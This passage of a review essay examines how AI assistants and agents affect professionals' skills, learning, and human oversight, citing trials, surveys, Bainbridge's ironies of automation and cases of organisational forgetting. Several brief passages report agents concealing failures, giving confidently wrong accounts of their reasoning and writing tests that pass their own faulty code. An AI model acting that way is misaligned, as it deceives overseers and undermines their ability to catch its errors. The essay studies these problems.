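The best evidence about AI and professionals' skills concerns learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic with 52 software developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and could search the web and read instructions. A randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant, which was GPT-4o in a chat window according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

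In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the developers with the assistant scored 50% on average and those without it 67%. The difference is about three quarters of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.738, *p* = 0.01). It amounts to 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the unaided group's score, though some later papers, including *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), misreport it as a 17% reduction. The AI group was barely faster, taking about 23 minutes over the tasks instead of 25, a difference that could easily be chance.

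The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding out why code fails and fixing it. This may be because the developers without AI ran into more errors specific to Trio, as an article in The Decoder points out, and had to understand the library to get past them. The developers with AI ran into fewer of these errors, so they had less chance to learn from them.

Some developers who used the assistant learned about as much as the group without it. The researchers watched screen recordings and grouped the developers by how they had used the assistant. Those who let it write all the code, or kept handing it their errors to fix, averaged below 40% on the quiz. Those who asked it about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% or more, as did those who had it generate code and then explain it. But each pattern covered only a handful of people, and the developers chose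 for themselves how to work. Perhaps those who asked for explanations were more curious and would have scored well anyway.

The developers who used the assistant in this trial failed to acquire a new skill rather than losing one they already had, and the trial ended too soon to show whether they would have caught up. At work, a developer who uses Trio every week might pick up the missing concepts by the end of the month, or might keep asking the assistant and never learn them. The assistant was also less capable than a coding agent, which can write the code, run it and fix its own errors without involving the developer. If the unaided group learned by struggling with errors, people who use agents might learn even less, but Shen and Tamkin did not test this.

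### When AI harms learning and when it helps

Students are less like a company's staff, but larger experiments with them show more clearly how a tool's design affects what people learn from it. Bastani and colleagues, whose trial Fan reviews, gave some of about 1,000 high-school students a GPT-4 tutor for mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chat version did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose version gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice, and their exam scores were not detectably lower than those of students who had never had AI. The researchers assigned the two versions at random, so this contrast is stronger evidence than the one between curious and incurious programmers. It doesn't prove that hints remove the harm completely, because the trial might have missed a small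 deficit.

In trials by Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 participants in total, people also did better with AI and then worse without it (*d* of about −0.42). The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In an experiment by Barcaui with 120 people, those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied traditionally. This suggests the disadvantage can last for weeks.

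AI can also help people learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which students who studied with an AI assistant scored higher on a supervised test, taken without AI, than students who studied without one. A single study session raised the scores of students without AI by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI added about a quarter as much again. Some of the extra gain remained a week later. The students with AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, so their advantage on it may be somewhat inflated. As in the Anthropic trial, people who asked for explanations benefited most. Those who used the assistant to generate text lost their advantage once they could no longer use it.

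In another trial, with 968 people, Kumar and colleagues had participants practise writing or speaking with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them. Participants improved by 0.98 standard deviations across most of the abilities measured. An AI system that criticises a claims handler's draft may therefore affect her skills quite differently from one that writes the letter for her.

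These results suggest that people learn when they do the thinking themselves, but not when the AI does it for them. Fan considers this a strong candidate explanation but not an established one. The experimenters could choose which tool people received, but they could not randomly assign how much thinking people did, because a student can read hints passively and a developer can study a finished answer closely.

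After ChatGPT's release, students on an online learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions spent less time on problems that ChatGPT could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests of what they remembered, so a teacher who saw only the unsupervised scores would have thought they were doing better. The data are observational, and students may have changed in other ways over the same period.

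### Less effort while the tool is on

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, an essay-writing study by Kosmyna and colleagues, mainly measured what people did while they had AI. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), the study followed 54 adults through three 20-minute essay sessions over four months. Some wrote with a language model, some with a search engine and some with neither. Those who used the language model were worse at quoting from the essay they had just written. The study also reported weaker brain connectivity, based on electrical activity recorded by scalp sensors (EEG) during the task.

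Poor recall of one's own essay is a real problem for someone who has to defend it in a meeting the next day. The EEG results are harder to interpret. People who hand over part of a task can be expected to think less about it, so a difference during the task does not show that their brains have changed permanently. Only 18 people came back for a further session in which they switched conditions, and only some of them went from using AI to writing without it. That is too few to show how months of AI use affect unaided writing. Stanković and colleagues also criticised the EEG analysis, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of detail about the procedures. Jolakoski and colleagues conclude that irreversible decline remains a hypothesis.

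For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers how much effort they had put into thinking when they used generative AI at work, and collected 936 examples. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Many said they spent less effort on producing material and more on checking it and fitting it into their work. But people are not always good judges of how hard they have thought, and the survey could not show cause and effect. For example, workers may trust AI most on easy tasks, which need little critical thinking with or without it.

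Researchers who observe behaviour directly have also found less effort. In an experiment with 117 people that Fan reviews, ChatGPT improved the participants' essays but not their knowledge of the subject, and records of their activity showed that they monitored their own work less. Budzyń and colleagues cite a study of mammograms in which doctors detected less when they expected support from a computer. Such an effect can appear the first time someone uses a tool, before any skill has faded. This is one more reason to be careful with the Polish results, because the detection rate may be the same for a doctor who makes less effort and one who has lost skill.

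### Customer-support workers during outages

The best evidence against a general loss of skill comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support workers. Their employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during conversations with customers. Workers received it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled gained the most. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work declined slightly.

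Technical faults sometimes interrupted the assistant, so the researchers could see how people worked without it. During these outages, workers remained more productive than they had been before they had the assistant. The gains were larger among those who had used it for longer and followed its suggestions more closely. The workers therefore appear to have learned from it, since their productivity should have returned to its old level if they had only been copying suggestions, and dropped below that level if they had lost skills.

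Outages are not randomised experiments, and customers may behave differently when a company's systems are failing. Productivity is also an incomplete measure of what a support worker knows. A worker may have memorised good phrases for common problems without getting better at diagnosing a rare one. But the researchers observed many people in their real jobs and compared their unaided work with how they had worked before.

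These workers may have learned, when the programmers in Anthropic's trial did not, because they saw many similar problems, each with an example of a good reply. They also still had to read the customer's message, decide whether the suggestion fitted and carry on the conversation. The programmers had one short session, and some of them never had to work out a solution. Starting skill matters too, because a beginner can learn a lot from an assistant that suggests better answers than her own, while an expert has less to gain and more to lose. This would fit the small decline in quality among the best workers, but they had the assistant at the time, so the decline does not show that they had lost any skill.

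### Size, speed and recovery

These results cannot sensibly be averaged into one rate of skill loss. A fall of 6 percentage points in adenoma detection depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on the doctor, and it cannot be compared directly with 17 points on a programming quiz. The direction of the effect also varies. In the learning experiments, people who had learned with AI and were then tested without it scored between about three quarters of a standard deviation worse and about a quarter better than people who had learned without it. Studies of skills that people already had found a disputed decline in Poland, no measurable change in Norway and an improvement in customer support.

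AI can hold back learning almost immediately, because no existing skill has to fade first. A programmer can use it to finish a single task without understanding her own work. A skill practised for decades probably takes much longer to fade, so if AI did make the Polish doctors' work worse within three months, they more likely changed their habits than forgot their skills. A doctor with a bad habit might recover within a few days if her manager told her that the AI had been permanently switched off, whereas a doctor who had lost the skill would need retraining.

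Researchers could distinguish lost skill from changes in habit or attention by testing people several times after they stop using AI. If performance recovers quickly without training, the problem was mostly habit or attention. The Norwegian trial comes closest to this, but it reports one average for the whole period after AI was removed, which could hide a brief dip. In the learning experiments, the longest delay before a test was Barcaui's 45 days, and his participants had no particular reason to catch up in the meantime. The only long recovery on record is that of the Finnish accountants, which took about two years, but nobody measured their skill. A better study would randomly assign experienced staff to work with or without AI for several months, then take the AI away and keep testing both groups. The Polish researchers have called for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor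 works both with and without AI in a random order.

Such trials would still reveal little about whole organisations, because they measure individuals. If one accountant in ten forgets how to calculate depreciation, the other nine can help her, but if all ten use the same software and forget the same thing, nobody can, even though the average loss per person might be small. None of the studies described here tests whether team members can still divide up a job, notice one another's mistakes or find the right person to ask once the AI is gone.

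Fan notes that one analysis of companies' records of AI use covers more than four million conversations but does not measure what users can do on their own, while the experiments that do measure this have about a thousand participants at most. AI researchers have paid little attention to deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on the subject, though a keyword search may have missed papers that used other words.

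Like the Finnish accounting program, the tools in these studies left people with part of the job. The doctors still moved the camera and removed the growths, and the support workers still talked to the customers. An agent that did the whole job would also take away the suggestions that the support workers seem to have learned from. Skill loss might then be faster or deeper than in any of these studies, but we can't estimate by how much from their results.

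## Why do people stop checking what agents produce?

When an agent takes over a whole job, the people who used to do it mainly have to check its work. Even people who could do this well often stop, because the agent is usually right, they have other things to do, and it produces more than they can read. Checking also gets harder over time if they never do the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this last difficulty in 1983, in automated industrial plants and aircraft.

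### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can add to the problems with human operators rather than solve them. Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. Operators then have to monitor the system and take over when it fails, but automation takes away the practice that would have prepared them to do this. Some of Bainbridge's premises fit AI agents better than others.

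Automation leaves people with the rare and difficult cases. This fits claims handling well, since an agent might settle hundreds of claims for cracked windscreens and refer one disputed warehouse fire to a person. It fits software development less well. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 13 of whom had programmed for at least seven years. Some kept the hard part by settling the design themselves and giving the agent small tasks. But they had chosen this division of labour, and some also gave agents work they did not know how to do themselves. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

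A difficult case may also never reach a person. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is out of control. A claims agent that finds no date on an invoice might likewise fill in a plausible one and pay the claim.

People take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need to be unusually good at the job, yet they are out of practice. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only been watching may perform like the novice. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Research on unused skills generally supports Bainbridge, though the studies of doctors who worked with AI in Poland and Norway had mixed results. A claims handler is better placed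 than an operator who hardly ever intervenes, because disputed fires give her regular practice at the hardest part of her job. But she no longer sees the easy cases, which taught her what a normal claim looks like. Bainbridge thought that removing the easy parts of a task could make the difficult parts harder.

Operators who take over also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge describes some who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which is impossible for someone who has to take over suddenly. Developers have a similar problem with code they did not write. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that a change as small as a font size had taken a good deal of time because it meant understanding the agent's code first. This is cognitive debt rather than a lost skill. The developer could at least take the time, whereas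 a pilot cannot stop the aircraft to study it. Bainbridge considered automatic shutdown the straightforward solution where it is simple and cheap. A firm can often pause a coding or claims agent, although pausing a claims agent helps less once the payments have gone out.

Her point about monitoring applies less directly to AI agents. She cites experiments in which even highly motivated people watching for rare events could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect those events instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not guarantee their attention either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A developer supervising an agent has the opposite problem, because text and code appear faster than anyone can read them. The log is a closer parallel, because people can also click "approve"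 without noticing what they are approving.

Firms often automate a decision because a computer makes it better than a person does. The person who checks the computer then has what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task", because they can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Some agents do not yet make better decisions than people. An insurer may use a claims agent only because it is cheaper than its handlers, and a handler with enough time can find the agent's mistakes. As agents improve, Bainbridge's argument applies to more of them.

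Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training people. Her paper is a short argument supported by a few earlier studies, and she did not measure how often operators fail. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited her argument with case studies from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies she described remained.

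### How experts miss errors they could have caught

A person can overlook an error without having lost any skill. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias and concluded that attention plays a central role in both. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A claims handler who is also answering the phone will attend to the customer rather than the agent, because the call will go badly if she doesn't, while the agent's work will probably be fine without her, as it is on most days.

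Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them. For example, a claims handler might overlook a forged receipt that the agent did not flag. In an error of commission, someone follows the system's bad advice, for example by rejecting a valid claim because the agent labelled it fraudulent.

Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. The bias also affected teams, so having a second person sign off may add less safety than a manager expects. These findings predate today's agents and cover only the kinds of training tried by 2010. They still cast doubt on the common assurance that experienced staff will catch an agent's mistakes if warned to be careful.

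A manager could instead have some employees do nothing but check, which would remove the competing tasks. But if the agent rarely made mistakes, those employees would have to stay attentive for long periods when little happened, which Bainbridge thought nobody could do.

### More steps than anyone can follow

Older decision aids typically gave a person one prediction or score to judge, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps before it delivers anything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what a supervisor would have to follow, including the agent's reasoning, its plans, the tools it selects, the information it passes to them and the exchanges between its components. An early mistake can affect every later step. If a claims agent opens last year's version of a policy at the second step, it may do the rest correctly and still send a well-written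 letter with the wrong payment in it. A supervisor would have to go back to the second step to find the error.

An agent's own account of its work is of limited help in checking it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which models' stated reasoning did not reflect how they had reached their answers, and other research in which agents' reports concealed failures. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that an agent was wrong about its reasons 10% of the time, and said it sounded so confident that you could not tell when it was wrong.

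Few of the 17 developers watched their agents at work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks were small and quick, so it was easier to review the result. But reviewing was also laborious, because when a developer asked for a correction, the agent might change something else too, and the developer had to read all the code again.

The developers therefore took shortcuts. Some judged the work by the agent's plan, and one said of the steps that followed, "I don't care what it does in between". But a plan shows only what the agent was supposed to do, and another developer said agents sometimes go off on a tangent. Others skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. When the work involved something unfamiliar, such as a library they had never used, some trusted the agent because they could not judge the result.

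Many also treated a passed test as proof that the code was right. Suppose an insurance policy has a limit of €5,000 and an excess (the part of a loss the customer bears) of €500. The policy applies the limit before subtracting the excess, so the insurer should pay €4,500 on a loss of €6,000. If an agent writes code that reverses the order, the code subtracts €500 from €6,000, applies the limit to the remaining €5,500, and pays €5,000. If the same agent writes the test, it will probably use €5,000 as the correct answer, and the code will pass.

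Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and the developers checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how it behaved, while another let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. The study is limited because 12 of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, and because interviews cannot show how many errors got through. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the researchers call for studies of longer and more complex tasks.

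### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they act. A developer may have to approve reading a file, running a test and installing a package, then approve much the same actions an hour later. Mitchell and colleagues call it "approval fatigue" when repeated requests lead users to stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users also want the job finished, and approving is the fastest way to finish it.

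A hypothetical example shows why a sensible person might stop checking. If one in 200 of an agent's requests would do harm and reading each one carefully takes 30 seconds, a developer must read for 100 minutes, on average, for every harmful request. Almost all of that time will seem wasted. The harmful request may also look like the rest, such as a command to delete a folder that differs by one word from a harmless command.

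According to Mitchell and colleagues, people who oversee high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act are expected to interpret the systems' outputs, stay alert to automation bias and override the system when necessary. Such rules barely address whether anyone can do this for every decision. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions do not prevent automation bias, a legal duty to be alert may not prevent it either.

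### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, argue in a position paper that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, agents demand more attention than people can give, so people take shortcuts. People also do less of the work themselves, so they lose the skill and judgement they need to check it well. If companies then use people's approvals to train new agents, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

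The evidence for these steps varies. For the shortcuts, the paper cites interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which are relevant but not independent support because Passi is an author of both papers. For approval fatigue, it cites a post by Anthropic (which sells a coding agent), a working paper, an anonymous online guide and a 2013 study of boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles. Only the 2013 study appeared in an academic journal, and it predates today's agents by a decade.

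The claim that people lose skill is based partly on the Polish colonoscopy study and the essay-writing experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues. Participants in these studies weren't supervising agents, and neither study establishes a lasting loss of skill.

The training loop is an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a potential loop. They cite evidence for parts of it, namely that companies commonly train language models on human feedback and that people prefer models that agree with them. But they give no example of an agent that became harder to oversee because tired people had approved its work. They also mention that companies are replacing some human feedback with AI feedback, which they see as another reason not to count on human feedback to correct agents. However, this change would also weaken the loop, because fewer careless approvals would reach the training data.

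The paper's slogan combines two effects, fatigue and loss of skill. Fatigue can set in within an afternoon, and a break may cure it. People lose skill over a longer period because the agent does the work, not because they oversee it. A developer who neither wrote nor reviewed code would presumably lose at least as much, so relieving people of oversight would not protect their skills. The paper does propose separate remedies, with breaks for fatigue and regular unaided work for skill.

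Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the user must authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The difference between the two tools is real, but it does not show that people cannot adapt. Some developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had already begun to adapt by giving agents smaller tasks and agreeing a plan in advance, so that they would have less to check and repair.

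### How many developers say they check

The most quoted figures on checking come from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). In October 2025, the company surveyed 1,149 people, mostly software developers, who had used AI at work in the past year. It reported that 96% do not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48% always check it before committing it (adding it to the project's recorded code). Sonar benefits if managers conclude that developers check too little, because it sells SonarQube, a code-checking tool that the report promotes in its final chapter.

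Sonar asked developers how far they agreed that they trusted AI code to be correct. The 96% are everyone except the 4% who agreed completely, so they include developers who somewhat agreed. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, an article prompted by a reported outage at Amazon, left out the word "fully" and reported that 96% don't trust AI code to be correct. The 48% are only those who agreed completely that they always check, so they exclude developers who somewhat agreed.

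At least 48% of all respondents have some doubt about AI code and may sometimes commit it unchecked, because 52% did not fully agree that they always check, and people who fully trust the code can make up at most 4 of those 52 percentage points. Skipping the check may be reasonable on a prototype, and 88% said their team or company used AI for prototypes and experiments. But 58% said it used AI for business-critical or mission-critical services, and the question about checking did not distinguish between these uses. It also did not define "check", which could mean reading every line or just running the tests.

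Other answers suggest that many developers know the risk but find checking laborious. In Sonar's survey, 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. Reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's for 38% of respondents and less for 27%. Almost all (95%) said they put at least some effort into reviewing, testing and correcting AI output. These answers are self-reported, and people may exaggerate how often they do something their employer expects.

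### Can practice, tests or a second AI replace close checking?

Reviewing may be a skill of its own, which people maintain by reviewing. Sonar found that 47% of developers chose reviewing and validating AI code as an important skill for the future, more than chose any other skill. Bainbridge's argument is compatible with this, since she accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience controlling the process and thinking about it. The best supporting evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of customer-support workers, who judged an AI assistant's suggestions all day. During outages, they still worked faster than they had before getting the assistant.

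But those workers also carried on the conversation themselves, and the customer's next message often showed whether an answer had worked. A claims handler who approves a wrong payment may never hear about it. Bainbridge thought that people develop the knowledge to handle unusual situations only by using it and getting feedback, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that practice alone does not cure complacency. Reviewing therefore seems most likely to preserve skill when the reviewer works out the answer herself and later learns what she missed, neither of which happens when she just clicks through four hundred approvals.

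Better explanations might make reviewing easier. According to slides on a NASA website, more automation causes greater problems when it fails, but transparency can reduce them by helping people understand the situation. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but warn that explanations can be wrong or make people trust a system too much. The accountants at AccComp had explanations of every step but seldom opened them.

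Tests could replace some human checking. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that if people took full responsibility for the test cases, they could treat the code as a black box and let AI regenerate it whenever the requirements changed. In the insurance example, someone who knew the policy would write a test with €4,500 as the correct result, and the agent's code would fail it. But a test covers only what somebody thought of. James Andersen, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that some of his clients complained of "lazy engineering", in which developers under pressure accept code that may pass a unit test (a check of one small part) but works badly with the rest of the system.

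A second AI reviewer can read everything without getting bored, but it helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two reviewers each miss one error in ten, together they miss only one in a hundred when their misses are unrelated, but still one in ten when they miss the same errors. One of the developers in the interviews ran the same prompt on two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but two agents may agree because they made the same mistake. In Sonar's survey, 55% said their team or company used AI for code review, and 47% of those users rated it very or extremely effective. These ratings are opinions rather than counts of the errors it caught. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, expects overloaded testers to turn to AI for help and recommends using conventional tests alongside it.

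Human reviewers miss errors too, so tests and AI reviewers only need to do better than the people they replace, at a cost the firm accepts. Neither the interviews nor Sonar's survey measured whether they do. Even if they do, somebody still has to know what the software should do and which cases could go wrong, and many of the people who know this learned it by doing the work. Bainbridge saw the same thing in the plants of her day. Former manual operators monitored the automatic systems using skills that, she warned, later generations could not be expected to have.

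## What is lost when experts leave and beginners are not trained?

A shipyard that lays off its welders and hires new ones two years later has to start again, even though the old welders may still weld well elsewhere. Economists call this loss of a firm's experience over time organisational forgetting. Some of that experience is in people, who leave or get out of practice, some is in routines, which lapse when nobody follows them, and some is in tools and plant, which firms replace or scrap. Two well-documented cases, involving an airliner and a material for nuclear warheads, predate AI agents.

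### Why Lockheed's planes began to take longer to build

*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) uses Lockheed's records of the labour needed for each of the 250 L-1011 airliners the company built between 1970 and 1984. Factories usually need less labour per unit as they gain experience, a pattern known as the learning curve. The first 112 planes fit this pattern well. The 112th took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth of what the first had taken. Later planes needed more labour, and the hours reached a second peak at plane 181, which Lockheed completed in March 1980.

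The usual learning curve cannot explain the rise, because it measures experience by the total number of planes built, which never falls. Benkard's model lets experience decay each month:

*E*ₜ = *δ* × *E*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ₋₁

Here *E*ₜ is the firm's experience in month *t*, *q*ₜ₋₁ is the number of planes it built in the month before, and *δ* is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. Benkard estimated *δ* at about 0.96, so after twelve months only 61% of the original experience is left (0.96¹² ≈ 0.61). In the same model, doubling the firm's experience cuts the labour needed for a plane by 35% to 40%. On these figures, if Lockheed had stopped production for a year, the next plane would have taken roughly 36% to 43% more labour than the last one before the stop.

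When orders fall, aircraft makers lay workers off, and they often cannot get the same people back when orders recover. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. A union contract added to the problem by letting senior workers move into vacant posts or displace junior colleagues during layoffs. A single vacancy could lead to as many as ten job changes, and the workers who moved had to learn their new jobs. A firm that dismisses its experts because an agent can do their work may also struggle to rehire them later.

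The peak came more than two years after Lockheed's workers went on strike in late 1977, so the strike does not explain it. A new version of the plane, with a shorter fuselage, explains more. Benkard estimated that only about 70% of the production tasks carried over from the older versions, so workers were partly learning a new job. Accounting for this lowered the estimated rate of forgetting, though it remained high.

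Benkard's records show the hours of labour but not who did the work, so he inferred forgetting from the timing of production. He could not tell how much of the loss came from individual workers forgetting and how much from people leaving or changing jobs. Both are plausible. Workers might forget a task because they repeated it only rarely, since one assembly could take a worker four weeks.

Benkard also explains why steady production can hide forgetting. If a factory makes the same number of planes every month, its records may look the same whether its workers learn slowly and forget nothing or learn faster and forget some of what they learn. Forgetting becomes visible when output is uneven. AI agents could hide it more thoroughly, because a firm's output can stay high while its staff do hardly any of the work. In the equation, *q* stands for the planes that Lockheed's workers built. If an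 accounting team's agent prepares every tax return, the firm might produce 300 returns a month while the team's own *q* is close to zero. The figure of 0.96 is not a reliable estimate for accountants, though, because it comes from manual work at one firm with unusual rules about who did which job.

### How the United States relearned to make Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. US plants made it in the 1980s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed to make Fogbank again. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the agency had kept few records of the process. Almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained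 of the old facilities.

The agency knew that Fogbank was one of the programme's highest risks and planned for it sensibly. It would build a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, and the agency interrupted the experiments when it moved their funding to other programmes. It gave up on the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. In a review of an earlier warhead, the agency had itself warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

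In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort to solve them failed, and the first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late. Only $22 million of the $69 million overrun went on fixing production. Another $23 million went on work on the substitute, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice.

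TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* relays an account of the technical problem from a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal. Most of the original staff had gone, so the agency reconstructed the process from historical records. The new Fogbank was purer than the old, but the warhead depended on the old level of impurity, so the agency had to revise the process to make the material less pure.

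People often cite Fogbank as a case of lost tacit knowledge, and the best reason to do so is that following the records was not enough. The original workers may have known that the impurity mattered and never written it down. But they may not have known either, and the old process may have produced the right material without anyone understanding why. In that case the right result depended on the plant and its methods, and the agency could have employed every one of the old workers and still made the same mistake.

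In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe for Fogbank. It said its difficulties were to be expected when starting to make a complex material in a new plant, but conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had complicated the work. The Center argued that poor planning and bad management had mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. GAO's findings support this, because the new plant's one-year delay almost exactly matches the warhead's. The loss of expertise made relearning necessary, but the agency might have finished on time if it had followed its own plan. It also had seven years' warning, while a firm may lose an AI agent with none.

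### How many departures can a software project survive?

Software developers measure this risk with the truck factor. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) defines it as the smallest number of developers who would have to be hit by a truck, or quit, before a project got into serious trouble. Researchers usually estimate it from the project's version history, which records who wrote and changed each file. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) describes a widely used algorithm that first identifies the experts on each file, based on how much of it they wrote. It then removes the developer who is an expert on the most files, counts the files left without an expert, and repeats this until more than half the files have none. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

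Suppose a payroll system has ten files. Ana is an expert on files 1 to 6, Ben on files 5 to 8, and Chloe on files 8 to 10. If Ana leaves, files 1 to 4 have no expert, which is fewer than half of the files. If Ben leaves too, files 1 to 7 have no expert, which is more than half, so the truck factor is 2.

*A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) used the algorithm on popular open-source projects and asked their developers whether losing the people it identified would cause trouble. Developers of 24 systems (39%) agreed. Developers of 27 others disagreed, and 21 of them explained that other people could take over. PocketHub had already lost its only key author and was in trouble, although the developer who replied also said that only three people worked on it, none of them full-time. Two other projects had survived the loss of their key authors.

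Some key developers who leave also come back. *Myth* (2024), a paper whose full title disputes that losing core developers is a critical issue for open-source communities, describes an earlier study of 18 projects. Every core developer in them took at least one break, and 45% stopped contributing entirely for a year or more, but those who abandoned a project had between a 35% and a 55% chance of returning. A low truck factor is therefore better understood as a warning than as a forecast of collapse. Companies can pay someone to take over, which makes recovery easier than in open-source projects, but only their own staff can read their code, and an expert who has left for a competitor is unlikely to return.

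### When one person supervises the agent

An agent can lower a team's truck factor quickly. Suppose Ana supervises an agent that adds 12 files to the payroll system, bringing the total to 22, and the version history records her as the author of the new files. If she left, 16 of the 22 files would have no expert, so the truck factor has fallen from 2 to 1.

Even that may be too optimistic, because the algorithm counts Ana as understanding every file under her name. If she only checked that the agent's code ran, then nobody understands 12 of the 22 files, and the project is already in the state that the truck factor is meant to warn about. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) argues that this makes the measure unfit for AI-written code. Writing a program used to be a reasonable sign of understanding it, but now the record shows only who submitted the code. If Ana, Ben and Chloe had each approved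 four of the agent's files without reading them, the algorithm would still return a truck factor of 2, the same as before the agent arrived, even though nobody understood those 12 files.

In one student team that Storey taught, only one member had supervised the AI, and even that member could not safely change the code. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) reports a similar gap among 33 students whose agents wrote both the specification and the code. One student described their own role as engineer and the AI's as bricklayer. On average, the students rated their knowledge of the code at 2.71, lower than their sense of owning the code (3.29) or the specification and application (3.27). Those who had read more of the agent's code tended to rate their knowledge higher, though the correlation was modest (0.35). The ratings are self-reported, and the students who were content not to know the code did not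 have to maintain it long term.

Agents can also make a team less dependent on one person. A programmer who inherits an old payroll system years after its developers left can ask an agent what a function does, where else the system uses it and what might break if she changes it. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found that open-source developers most often hand agents tedious jobs such as documentation and testing. Many developers try to avoid these jobs, so systems may end up better documented than they otherwise would be.

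How much an agent can help recover lost knowledge depends on whether that knowledge is in the records. An agent can work out from the code that the payroll system rounds overtime down to the nearest quarter of an hour, but not that the company agreed to this with a union in 2009, if nobody wrote that down. This difficulty led Naur to doubt that documents could replace a program's authors. The staff who reconstructed Fogbank had historical records, and an agent given those records might also have recommended a process that made the material too pure. Good records are still worth keeping. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) cites production records from the closed Rocky Flats weapons plant as an example of old data that still help with new work. But once the experts on a system have left, they can no longer correct an agent's explanation of it.

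A firm might reasonably prefer to depend on an agent rather than on Ana, because an agent doesn't retire. But the supplier can suspend the agent, change it or raise its price, and all the supplier's customers may then be looking for someone like Ana in the same week.

### Junior work as training

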